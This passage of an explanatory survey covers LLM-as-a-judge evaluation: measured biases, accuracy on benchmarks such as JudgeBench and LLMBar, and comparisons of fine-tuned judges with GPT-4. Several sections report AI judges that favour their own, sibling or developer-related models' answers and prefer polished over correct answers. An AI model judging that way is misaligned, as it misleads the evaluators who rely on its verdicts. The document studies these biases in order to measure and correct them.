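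Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of people and other models more often than chance. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. When the researchers used fine-tuning to raise or lower this ability, self-preference rose or fell with it roughly linearly. After checking several simpler explanations, they concluded that recognition contributes to self-preference.

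Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next word. A model's own text normally has low perplexity for that model, so favouring familiar text would produce self-preference. It would also lead judges to favour low-perplexity text that somebody else wrote. They found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

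*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, offers some indirect evidence on whether judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. Self-preference fell slightly when the judges were told who wrote each answer, though it should have risen if recognition caused the bias. This doesn't rule recognition out, because a judge might hold back when told that an answer is its own.

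### Separating favouritism from quality

If a strong model picks its own answers on 70% of pairs, it may be biased, or its answers may really be better that often. Early measurements often did not separate these explanations. To do so, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of equal quality. It tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were often more biased. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts for quality statistically, and its method allows for possible differences in how models and people use a rating scale.

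Another approach is to have different judges rank the same answer. The medical study compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The quality of the answer can't explain the gap, since all the judges ranked the same answer, although a judge could in principle see a merit in its own answer that the others miss.

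In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to model families, meaning models that one developer released under one name. They took answers to 194 prompts from four open-weight families and had a judge from each family compare every pair of answers in both orders. Each family's answers came from a different model than its judge, so no judge saw its own answers. With 6 pairs of families, 2 orders and 4 judges, this produced 9,312 verdicts.

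In the table, support is a family's win rate with ties and conflicting verdicts as half a win, and the last two columns are in percentage points:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Gap between judges | Gap between families, own judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
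| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column shows how much more each judge supports its own family than the other three. It is a misleading measure of bias because it closely tracks the families' overall strength (r = 0.95). Qwen's judge appears very biased and Yi's not at all, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest. The gap between judges cancels out this strength, and by that measure the Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally.

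On average, a model family gained 6.7 points when the judge was from the same family. To check this result, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their regression, and the same-family coefficient changed little, from 0.370 to 0.382. This check is fairly weak, because the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Removing Qwen as a judge lowered the average gain from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The judges also reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order was swapped, which hides any favouritism on those pairs. On the pairs with stable verdicts, the average gain was 21.1 points, but these pairs are a selected group and some judges contributed far more of them than others, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate.

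Familiarity statistically explains much of the pattern. The judges gave each word or word fragment a typical probability of about 0.50 in answers from models in their own family, compared with 0.25 in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not interpret the 61% as a causal share. Related models may write text that is easier for the judge to predict and also closer to what the judge was trained to value, and the probabilities cover only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would vary how predictable the answers are without changing their quality.

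### Favouritism in current judges

Those four families date from 2024. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested newer judges on 4,000 votes that people cast in Chatbot Arena in 2025. For each developer, they calculated how much more often a judge favoured its models than the voters did. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with ties as half a win:

| Judge | Its own developer's models | Own developer minus the average for other developers |
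|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7.4 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +19.3 |

Three of the five judges appear to favour their own developer, but the rest of the data makes this less clear. Opus also favoured Google's models by 8.1 points, and Sonnet favoured them by 9.1, more than it favoured Anthropic's own. Both judges' large figures in the last column come mostly from rating Mistral's and Alibaba's models far lower than voters did. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different developers but have nearly the same preferences. Each rated Anthropic's models 10 to 11 points lower than voters did, and Google's and OpenAI's models 10 to 16 points higher. Flash-Lite's pattern looks like a bias towards its own developer, Google, but Haiku is Anthropic's model and shows the same pattern,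 so a shared preference for certain kinds of answers is at least as good an explanation for both.

*Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026 by Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, found that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than human voters choose them. The 70% is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the same model as judge would choose them in 68%. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026, and most favoured both their own answers and those of sibling models. The judges also agreed with each other far more often than with the voters, so some of the 70% may reflect preferences that many judges share and voters don't. Comparing each judge's choices with those of the other eleven on the same answers would remove that part.

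Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those written by models from their own family.

The usual advice is to choose a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the judge can still be biased. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's models by 24.5 points relative to voters. Models from different developers can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour models trained on text generated by the judge itself, by a model in its family, or by a model with which it has an inheritance relationship. Developers often don't publish the sources of their training data, so an evaluator may be unable to check for such links.

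Changing the judge's instructions has had mixed effects on self-preference. When Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges score separate dimensions of quality instead of giving one overall verdict, self-preference fell by 31.5%. In the medical study, removing the scoring criteria did not reduce self-preference, which suggests that the criteria were not its source.

### Answers in different languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether the language of an answer affects the verdict. They asked seven judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, which professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each question therefore has the same content in every language.

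When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B, were close to guessing in the two African languages. Accuracy was lower in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian, even though Italian has far less training text. The gap between languages was smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. These errors don't favour either answer, but they make a judge much less useful to a team building a Swahili chatbot.

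The judge showed a real preference when one answer was in English and the other was not. Zhou and colleagues measured it by comparing the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English with its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. If these accuracies were 85% and 65%, for example, the judge would pick the English answer 85% of the time when it was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong, or 60% of the time overall. A judge that ignored language would pick it 50% of the time.

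When the question was in English, the judges mostly leaned towards the English answer. When the question was in the other language, they differed. Aya-Expanse-32B, a model designed for many languages, almost always leaned towards the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, a fine-tuned multilingual judge, almost always leaned towards the answer in the other language.

This study also tests the familiarity explanation, because English is usually easier for a model to predict. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and M-Prometheus favoured English answers over Chinese ones even when the two were equally predictable. Familiarity therefore explains only part of the language preference.

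An evaluator can avoid the judge's preference for one language over another by comparing only answers in the same language. This isn't always possible, for instance when one chatbot replies in English to a question in Portuguese, though that reply may deserve to lose anyway. Restricting comparisons this way also doesn't fix the judge's low accuracy in Yoruba, which requires either a judge that knows the language better or human raters who speak it.

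### Errors the judge cannot see

The biases so far involve something other than what an answer claims, but a judge may also not know which answer is right. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to measure this. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions several times each, and checked the answers automatically. For each question that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave them 350 pairs. Because one model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely on differences in style or favour its own text.

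GPT-4o scored 50.9% as a judge when the prompt asked only for its preference, and 56.6% when the prompt told it to work out its own answer first. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with built-in reasoning from 2024, scored 75.4% with the second prompt. GPT-4o's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well later reasoning models judge.

JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders and counts conflicting verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed separately each time would score 25%, not 50%. A judge that recognised the correct answer on a third of pairs and guessed on the rest would score 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%. So GPT-4o probably recognised the correct answer more often than "just above chance" suggests, and some of its failures were order effects that an order swap would expose. The benchmark is also unusually hard for GPT-4o, because Tan and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o itself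 answered unreliably.

The remaining errors are serious because swapping the order of the answers or repeating the comparison doesn't reveal them. If a judge makes the same algebra mistake as one of the answers, it will prefer that answer in both orders and on every run, and explain its choice confidently. The best correction is to determine correctness without relying on the judge's own solution, by running the code or giving the judge a verified solution to compare with. Having the judge solve the problem first helps only to the extent that it can solve it.

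Many important comparisons have no verified solution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers read the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match these preferences 77% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

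A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 correct verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. This is clearly worse than the human estimate but barely distinguishable from guessing.

A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before its verdict and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both figures. It might also change the labels, since they record what researchers preferred after a short reading and a discussion. Nobody has yet carried out the proposals to see which ones work.

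## Where GPT-4, Auto-J and PandaLM disagree

GPT-4, Auto-J and PandaLM can produce three different win rates when judging the same two models. They differ in how often they match human verdicts, how often they declare a tie, and which model they pick when the two are close. Much of this variation comes from how their developers built them.

### Instructions, GPT-3.5's verdicts and GPT-4's verdicts

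GPT-4 is a general-purpose model that judges by the criteria in its prompt, while Auto-J and PandaLM learned to judge from example verdicts, most of them written by other language models.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, trained a judge for a narrow job, choosing the best training settings when fine-tuning a small model. They had five models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia) answer requests from Alpaca, a public dataset. For each pair of answers, GPT-3.5 wrote a verdict, a short reason and a reference answer. The researchers discarded examples where GPT-3.5's verdict changed with the order of the answers, then trained LLaMA-7B on the remaining examples, about 300,000 in all. The resulting judge, PandaLM-7B, gives its verdict before its reason.

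Auto-J learned from far fewer examples. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with public datasets in which people had compared two answers. They sorted the prompts into 58 scenarios, wrote 332 criteria for them, and had GPT-4 judge each pair using the criteria for its scenario. They kept only the judgments that matched the human label, up to 100 per scenario, for a total of 3,436. They added 960 GPT-4 critiques of single answers so that Auto-J could also score answers individually. Then they trained Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-chat on all of it, showing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Auto-J isn't given the criteria when it judges, so it has to apply what it learned from GPT-4's examples. It writes its analysis before its verdict.

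Both filters remove bad verdicts, but they probably also remove hard pairs. Auto-J never trained on pairs where GPT-4's verdict differed from the human label, and the two responses in such pairs are often close in quality.

### Auto-J's test

To test Auto-J, Li and colleagues set aside 24 pairs of responses per scenario, 1,392 in all, each with a human label. They gave every judge each pair in both orders, and counted a judge as agreeing with the label only if its verdict matched the label both times.

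| Judge | Agreement with the human label | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement where the verdict was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 72.5% |
| Auto-J | 55.0% | 83.4% | 65.9% |
| PandaLM | 38.9% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The last column is the first divided by the second. PandaLM changed its verdict on a third of the pairs, and each change counted as an error. On the verdicts that survived the swap it trails GPT-4 by 14 points, not 23. (The surviving pairs differ from judge to judge, so this is only a rough comparison.)

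These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A judge that picked one of the three verdicts at random, separately in each order, would score 11%. But people labelled 27% of the pairs as ties, so a judge that called everything a tie would score 27%, not far below PandaLM.

The gap between GPT-4 and Auto-J also depends heavily on the task. On code, GPT-4 agreed with the labels 68.3% of the time and Auto-J 47.5%. On general communication, Auto-J was slightly ahead, 55.2% to 52.4%. Most test pairs came from the same datasets as Auto-J's training examples, which may have helped it.

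### The judges on each other's tests

A fairer comparison needs tests that neither fine-tuned judge grew up on. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran the published versions of several fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets and on two outside benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

| Test | GPT-4 | Auto-J | PandaLM |
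|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM's test | 75.8% | 72.2% | 69.0% |
| Auto-J's test | 56.9% | 53.6% | 40.0% |
| JudgeLM's test | 84.2% | 77.8% | 66.4% |
| MT-Bench | 66.9% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 93.5% | 70.0% | 59.0% |
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | 64.2% | 20.9% | 16.5% |

JudgeLM is another fine-tuned judge from 2023. GPT-4 supplied the labels for its test, which gives GPT-4 an advantage in that row.

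GPT-4 leads on every test, but by very different margins. Auto-J comes within four points of it on both Auto-J's and PandaLM's tests. Auto-J also beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, so a judge doesn't always come out ahead on the test made for it. On MT-Bench, PandaLM beats Auto-J, and both fall well behind GPT-4. Huang and colleagues used MT-Bench's conversations with a follow-up question, whereas both fine-tuned judges were trained only on single exchanges.

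### When the worse answer looks better

The largest gaps between the judges are on LLMBar, a benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 419 pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. Experts independently labelled a sample of the pairs and agreed on 94% of them, far more than the raters for MT-Bench or AlpacaFarm did, so a pair usually has a correct verdict.

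The researchers designed the 134 Neighbor pairs to mislead judges. For each pair, they took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one that asked for something different. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger model's, or in some cases a person's, answer to the similar one. For example, if the original instruction asks for a one-sentence summary of a story and the similar one asks for a review, the plain summary is correct but the well-written review looks more impressive.

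Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs. PandaLM scored 16.5%, so reversing its verdicts would be much more accurate than trusting them. PandaLM must be able to tell the answers apart to score that far below chance. Both it and Auto-J mostly choose the more polished answer.

The way Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs makes the test harder for PandaLM than for GPT-4. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders and discarded any pair on which most of the eight verdicts were correct. PandaLM was trained on output from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so the filter kept pairs that GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong. But Auto-J was trained on output from GPT-4 and scored nearly as low, so the filter is probably not the main reason for PandaLM's low score.

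Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's score from 64.2% to 78.7% by adding a few rules to the prompt, such as checking first whether an answer carries out the instruction. The score reached 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and answer before judging. Huang and colleagues attribute their GPT-4 results to version 1106, but all five of their LLMBar figures match those Zeng and colleagues had published for an older version, 0613, with the plainest prompt. Huang and colleagues probably reused those figures. If so, the row compares the fine-tuned judges with an older GPT-4 at its weakest.

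### One comparison, four sets of verdicts

Accuracy on a mixed test doesn't show what happens to a win rate. For that, Wang, Yu and colleagues' paper is more useful, because it breaks down PandaLM's test by the two models in each pair. These are the results for LLaMA-7B against Pythia-6.9B on 94 prompts, with conflicting verdicts from the two orders counted as ties:

| Rater | LLaMA wins | Pythia wins | Ties | LLaMA's win rate, ties dropped | Ties as half |
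|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 58 | 27 | 9 | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 17 | 25 | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49 | 16 | 29 | 75% | 68% |
| PandaLM-7B | 35 | 28 | 31 | 56% | 54% |

GPT-4, Auto-J, PandaLM and the human raters all prefer LLaMA. When ties count as half a win, GPT-4 and the humans are two to three points apart on LLaMA's lead. When ties are dropped, GPT-4 puts the lead seven points higher than the humans do, mostly because it declared 25 ties and they declared only nine.

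PandaLM's figure is low under either rule. On the 63 pairs where PandaLM picked a winner, the 95% confidence interval for LLaMA's win rate runs from about 43% to 68%. That range includes 50%, so a developer with only PandaLM's verdicts couldn't have told which model was better, although the human verdicts make it fairly clear. PandaLM is a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, so self-preference would have raised its figure rather than lowered it.

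When comparing Bloom with Pythia, the human raters preferred Pythia 49 to 47 and GPT-4 preferred it 33 to 32, but PandaLM preferred Bloom 36 to 31. None of these margins is distinguishable from an even split. In the other nine pairings of the five models, all three judges pick the same winner.

### How often the judges must disagree

Nearly all the figures above measure agreement with human labels, so they give only a minimum for how often two judges disagree with each other.

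Suppose one judge is right on a share a of the pairs and another is right on a share b of the same pairs. Let p be the share that only the first judge gets right and q the share that only the second gets right. Then a − b = p − q, because the pairs that both get right cancel out. The judges' verdicts differ on every pair that only one of them gets right, so they disagree on at least p + q of the pairs. Since p + q can't be smaller than |p − q|,

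disagreement ≥ |a − b|.

On Auto-J's test, GPT-4 and PandaLM therefore had different results on at least 23.4% of pairs, Auto-J and PandaLM on at least 16.1%, and GPT-4 and Auto-J on at least 7.3%. A verdict that changes with the order of the two answers counts here as a separate result. On the Neighbor pairs, GPT-4 and PandaLM differed on at least 47.7%, and GPT-4 and Auto-J on at least 43.3%.

The true disagreement rates may be much higher than these minimums. Two judges that are each right 60% of the time could agree on every pair, but they could also disagree on 80% of pairs if they never made a mistake on the same one. Auto-J and PandaLM also share many errors. They scored 20.9% and 16.5% on the Neighbor pairs, so both must have been wrong on at least 62.6% of them.

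Verdict counts sometimes establish a higher minimum rate of disagreement between two judges than accuracy scores do. In an appendix to JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues list each judge's verdict counts for 350 pairs, each judged in both orders. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of the 700 judgments and Auto-J in 33, so they must have differed on at least 446, or 64%. Their JudgeBench scores of 13.1% and 36.6% imply a minimum of only 23.5%.

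*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) comes close to measuring agreement with GPT-4 directly. It tested several judges on 5,000 questions with answers from 11 models, using labels that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers then checked and revised. Auto-J matched these labels on 74.9% of pairs and PandaLM on 68.6%, while GPT-3.5, without special training, matched them on 73.8%. PandaLM's 68.6% may overstate its agreement, because its average recall, which gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, was 38.8%. A judge that always gave the same verdict would get 33.3%.

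These results pool many models, so they don't show how much a particular win rate would change with a different judge. No published study appears to have all three judges compare the same two models. *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) uses both PandaLM and GPT-4 to evaluate a training method, and it drops ties from PandaLM's score. If PandaLM declares ties as often as it did on JudgeBench, dropping them discards about two thirds of its verdicts.

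### Why they differ

The quality of the verdicts a judge was trained on could explain some of the disagreement. PandaLM, which learned from GPT-3.5, scores slightly below it on two tests, with 59.3% against 63.0% on PandaLM's own test and 38.9% against 42.7% on Auto-J's. But a judge can also score higher than the model it learned from. The largest JudgeLM model, which learned from GPT-4, agreed with the human labels on PandaLM's test 75.2% of the time, while GPT-4 had scored 66.5% in Wang, Yu and colleagues' evaluation.

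The base model matters too. When Wang, Yu and colleagues made a PandaLM from a 70-billion-parameter model instead, its accuracy on their test rose from 59.3% to 66.9%. Some further results on Auto-J's test help separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the training data:

- LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model underneath Auto-J, scored 29.8% before it had any training as a judge.
- PandaLM, with 7 billion parameters and its own training data, scored 40.0%.
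- Vicuna-7B, a chat model of PandaLM's size that Huang and colleagues trained on Auto-J's data, scored 47.6%.
- Auto-J, with 13 billion parameters and the same data, scored 53.6%.

The first figure comes from Li and colleagues and the others from Huang and colleagues. By this rough accounting, training a 7-billion-parameter model on Auto-J's data closes a little over half of the gap between PandaLM and Auto-J, and using a larger base model closes the rest. Vicuna is probably a better starting point than the original LLaMA, so the data may account for somewhat less of the improvement. The test also favours Auto-J's data because both came from the same sources.

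Ties explain another part of the disagreement, and they affect GPT-4 as much as PandaLM. The human labels for the 999 pairs in PandaLM's test include 105 ties, while GPT-4 declared 330 and PandaLM 297. GPT-4 must therefore have declared a tie on at least 225 pairs for which people had picked a winner. Those ties make up at least two thirds of its roughly 335 errors (its accuracy was 66.5%). Many may be order effects, since the researchers recorded a tie when the two answer orders gave conflicting verdicts. The same calculation for PandaLM gives at least 192 such ties among about 407 errors, so PandaLM seems to name the wrong winner more often than GPT-4 does.

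PandaLM also has a short context window of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers on JudgeBench. A judge that isn't given the start of either answer may reasonably rate them equal.

Huang and colleagues' broader explanation is that fine-tuning on one task turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which sorts familiar inputs well but no longer follows instructions in general. Their best evidence is an experiment with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that only classifies text. After training on PandaLM's data, it scored 72.3% on PandaLM's test, about the same as Vicuna-7B with the same training, so Vicuna's ability to write explanations gave it no advantage. On JudgeLM's test, models trained on the same data also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had produced that data. Using several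 judges trained on the same data may therefore add little independent information.

When Huang and colleagues asked PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, it still gave the verdict first, in its old format. The same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%.

Other results fit the theory less well. Huang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned judges performed about the same when the prompt was changed to focus on one aspect, such as safety. This holds for most of their tests, but on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, Auto-J's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 86.9% with the safety prompt, so it evidently still responded to that instruction. GPT-4 scored 98.8%.

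It's also doubtful that fine-tuning made these judges prefer polished answers. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 general-purpose models on LLMBar. LLaMA-2-13B and a version of GPT-3.5 both scored 36.4% on LLMBar's four misleading subsets combined, while Auto-J's results on the same subsets average about 25%. Weak models of that period already tended to be misled by polished answers, and fine-tuning on ordinary preference data at best didn't correct this.

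### What fine-tuned judges are good for

A fine-tuned judge can still be useful despite these limitations. An evaluator can run it on a private machine, so confidential answers don't have to be sent to another company. Its weights stay the same unless the evaluator changes them, whereas a company can change the model behind an online service without notice. It can also be very fast. Zhu and colleagues report that their smallest JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors when it didn't write explanations.

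PandaLM also worked for its intended purpose, choosing training settings. Its developers used it to choose among 80 combinations of settings for each of the five small models, then compared its choices with the Alpaca project's settings, which many developers used by default. Human experts judged 170 answers per model. On average, they preferred PandaLM's choice on 79.8 prompts and the default on 25.2, with the rest ties. A judge that is right on only 59% of pairs can still pick good settings, because many of its errors cancel out over a set of prompts. The experiment doesn't show that PandaLM chose as well as GPT-4 would have, because only PandaLM made the selection. Trying 80 combinations also gives even a mediocre judge a good chance of beating one default.

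A fine-tuned judge is therefore easiest to justify when the answers resemble its training data and the evaluator has checked its verdicts on a sample of them. Huang and colleagues accept this, and propose using the fine-tuned judge when its confidence is high and sending the remaining comparisons to GPT-4.

### Why one judge has several published accuracies

A reader who looks up Auto-J's accuracy on its own test will find figures from 43% to 77%. All of them can be correct:

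| Auto-J's accuracy on its own test | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 55.0% | Li and colleagues | Both orders, ties included, conflicting verdicts wrong |
| 53.6% | Huang and colleagues | A rerun of the published model |
| 43.5% | Kim and colleagues | Each answer scored separately, equal scores count as a tie |
| 76.6% | Kim and colleagues | Pairs that people labelled as ties left out |

The last two come from *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024). Dropping the ties removes more than a quarter of the pairs. The separate scores run only from 1 to 5, so many answers get equal scores, often when the human raters did not see them as equal. On MT-Bench, the same two methods give Auto-J 42.6% and 69.1%, and Huang and colleagues' figure of 51.7% lies between them.

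PandaLM-7B scored 59.3% on its own test in its developers' paper and 69.0% in Huang and colleagues' rerun. Swapping the order of the answers may explain much of the difference. When the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, Wang, Yu and colleagues counted the result as a tie. People declared a tie only 10.5% of the time on this test, so most of those ties were bound to be wrong. If Huang and colleagues judged each pair once, PandaLM would have been right on some of those pairs by chance. GPT-4's score rose by a similar amount, from 66.5% to 75.8%, though the version of GPT-4 may also have changed.

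On Auto-J's test, by contrast, GPT-4's score fell from 62.3% with version 0613 to 56.9% with version 1106. Auto-J's score fell by only a little more than a point between the same two papers, so GPT-4's lead shrank from 7.3 points to 3.3. A claim that a judge "approaches GPT-4" needs to specify the GPT-4 version and the prompt.

Small margins between judges deserve particular suspicion. The PandaLM paper's abstract states that the 70-billion-parameter version, PandaLM-70B, surpasses GPT-4. Its lead in accuracy is 66.9% to 66.5%, or four pairs out of 999. The lead looks much larger in F1, which combines precision and recall, at 69.2% to 61.8%. But PandaLM-70B's recall exactly equals its accuracy, which always happens when recall is averaged across verdicts in proportion to how common each one is. GPT-4's recall differs from its accuracy. The researchers apparently averaged the two judges' results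 in different ways, so their F1 scores aren't comparable.

### Newer fine-tuned judges

Later developers changed both the base models and the training data. Kim and colleagues built Prometheus 2 by training one copy of a model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then merging their weights. Its training data covers 1,000 criteria, which an evaluator can specify in the prompt. Excluding pairs that people judged to be ties, the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 75.1% of Auto-J's test pairs. This is close to Auto-J's 76.6%, although Auto-J had the advantage of being tested on its own pairs and has about twice as many parameters.

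Liu and colleagues compared a larger Prometheus 2 and another fine-tuned judge, OffsetBias, with the general-purpose models from which their developers had built them. These tests have no ties, so guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, misleading | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, general-purpose | 80.5% | 58.9% | 73.0% |
| Prometheus 2, from Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% | 37.3% | 76.0% |
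| Llama 3 8B, general-purpose | 70.5% | 43.6% | 72.5% |
| OffsetBias, from Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, version 0613 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% |

Like Auto-J and PandaLM, Prometheus 2 is a little better than its base model on ordinary pairs and far worse on misleading ones. OffsetBias, which was trained on data designed to counter biases, improves on its base model everywhere. On the misleading pairs, it matches the GPT-4 of 2023 with only 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a judge not to be misled by polish, if the training data includes examples where the polished answer is wrong.

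Training as a judge also helped on difficult questions with a correct answer, but not enough to match reasoning models. Tan and colleagues tested two judges that the company Skywork had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1. On JudgeBench, the smaller one scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for its base model. The larger one scored 57.4%, compared with 52.3% for its base model, which put it level with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored 80.9% at its highest effort setting.

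Careful prompting can replace fine-tuning in some cases. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) describes an automated search for good combinations of open model, prompt and settings. All the judges it found clearly outperformed PandaLM on PandaLM's own test without any special training. One with fewer than 10 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter PandaLM. In another of the paper's comparisons, PandaLM-7B did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

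Fine-tuned judges are still improving. *FairJudge* (2026) introduces judges with 2 to 8 billion parameters that agree with the human labels on PandaLM's test substantially more often than general-purpose models of similar size do. But the answers in that test come from small models of early 2023, so a high score is weak evidence that a judge can compare current models.

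## What changing the judge does to model rankings

Developers usually care more about which model wins overall than about single verdicts. GPT-4 and PandaLM often gave different verdicts on the same pair of answers, but they picked the same overall winner in most pairings of the five models on PandaLM's test. A judge's mistakes are more likely to change the winner when they favor one model more often than the other.

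### From wrong verdicts to a wrong win rate

Suppose people prefer model A on a share p of pairs and model B on the rest. When people prefer A, the judge agrees with probability q₁. When they prefer B, it agrees with probability q₂. If the judge never declares a tie, it gives A a win rate of

w = p·q₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q₂)

The first term counts the wins that A deserves and gets. The second counts the wins that A gets by mistake. Here are two invented judges, with people preferring A on 55% of pairs:

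| | q₁ | q₂ | Correct verdicts | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even judge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 53% |
| Lopsided judge | 0.70 | 0.90 | 79% | 43% |

Both judges are right on about four pairs in five, and they could agree with each other on as many as 90% of pairs. But the even judge puts A ahead and the lopsided judge puts B ahead. Rearranging the formula shows why:

w − ½ = (q₁ + q₂ − 1)(p − ½) + (q₁ − q₂)/2

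The first part is A's real lead, which both judges' errors shrink from five points to three. The second part is the judge's lean, which is zero for the even judge and takes ten points off A for the lopsided one.

Chance can reverse a smaller lead more easily. With 500 prompts, B would come out ahead about one time in 80 if people judged the pairs, and about one time in 11 if the even judge did. More prompts would solve that problem, but with the lopsided judge they would only give a more precise estimate of 43%. That judge puts A ahead only if people prefer A on more than two thirds of pairs, so its lean reverses A's lead unless that lead is large.

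A judge that favors longer answers, or answers from a model related to it, can have different values of q₁ and q₂. An evaluator can use some human labels to estimate both values and correct the win rate.

On a leaderboard that compares every model with one baseline, a judge's lean doesn't always change the order. If q₁ and q₂ were the same for every model and added up to more than 1, w would rise with p, so the judge could get every win rate wrong and still rank the models correctly. Apart from chance, the order changes only when the error rates differ between models.

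### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of models and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs that are in opposite orders in the two rankings is (1 − τ)/2. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.64 means that about eight pairs are in opposite orders. A variant called tau-b adjusts for tied ranks.

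Other papers report Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Spearman's ρ is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same pair of rankings, so the two aren't directly comparable across papers.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

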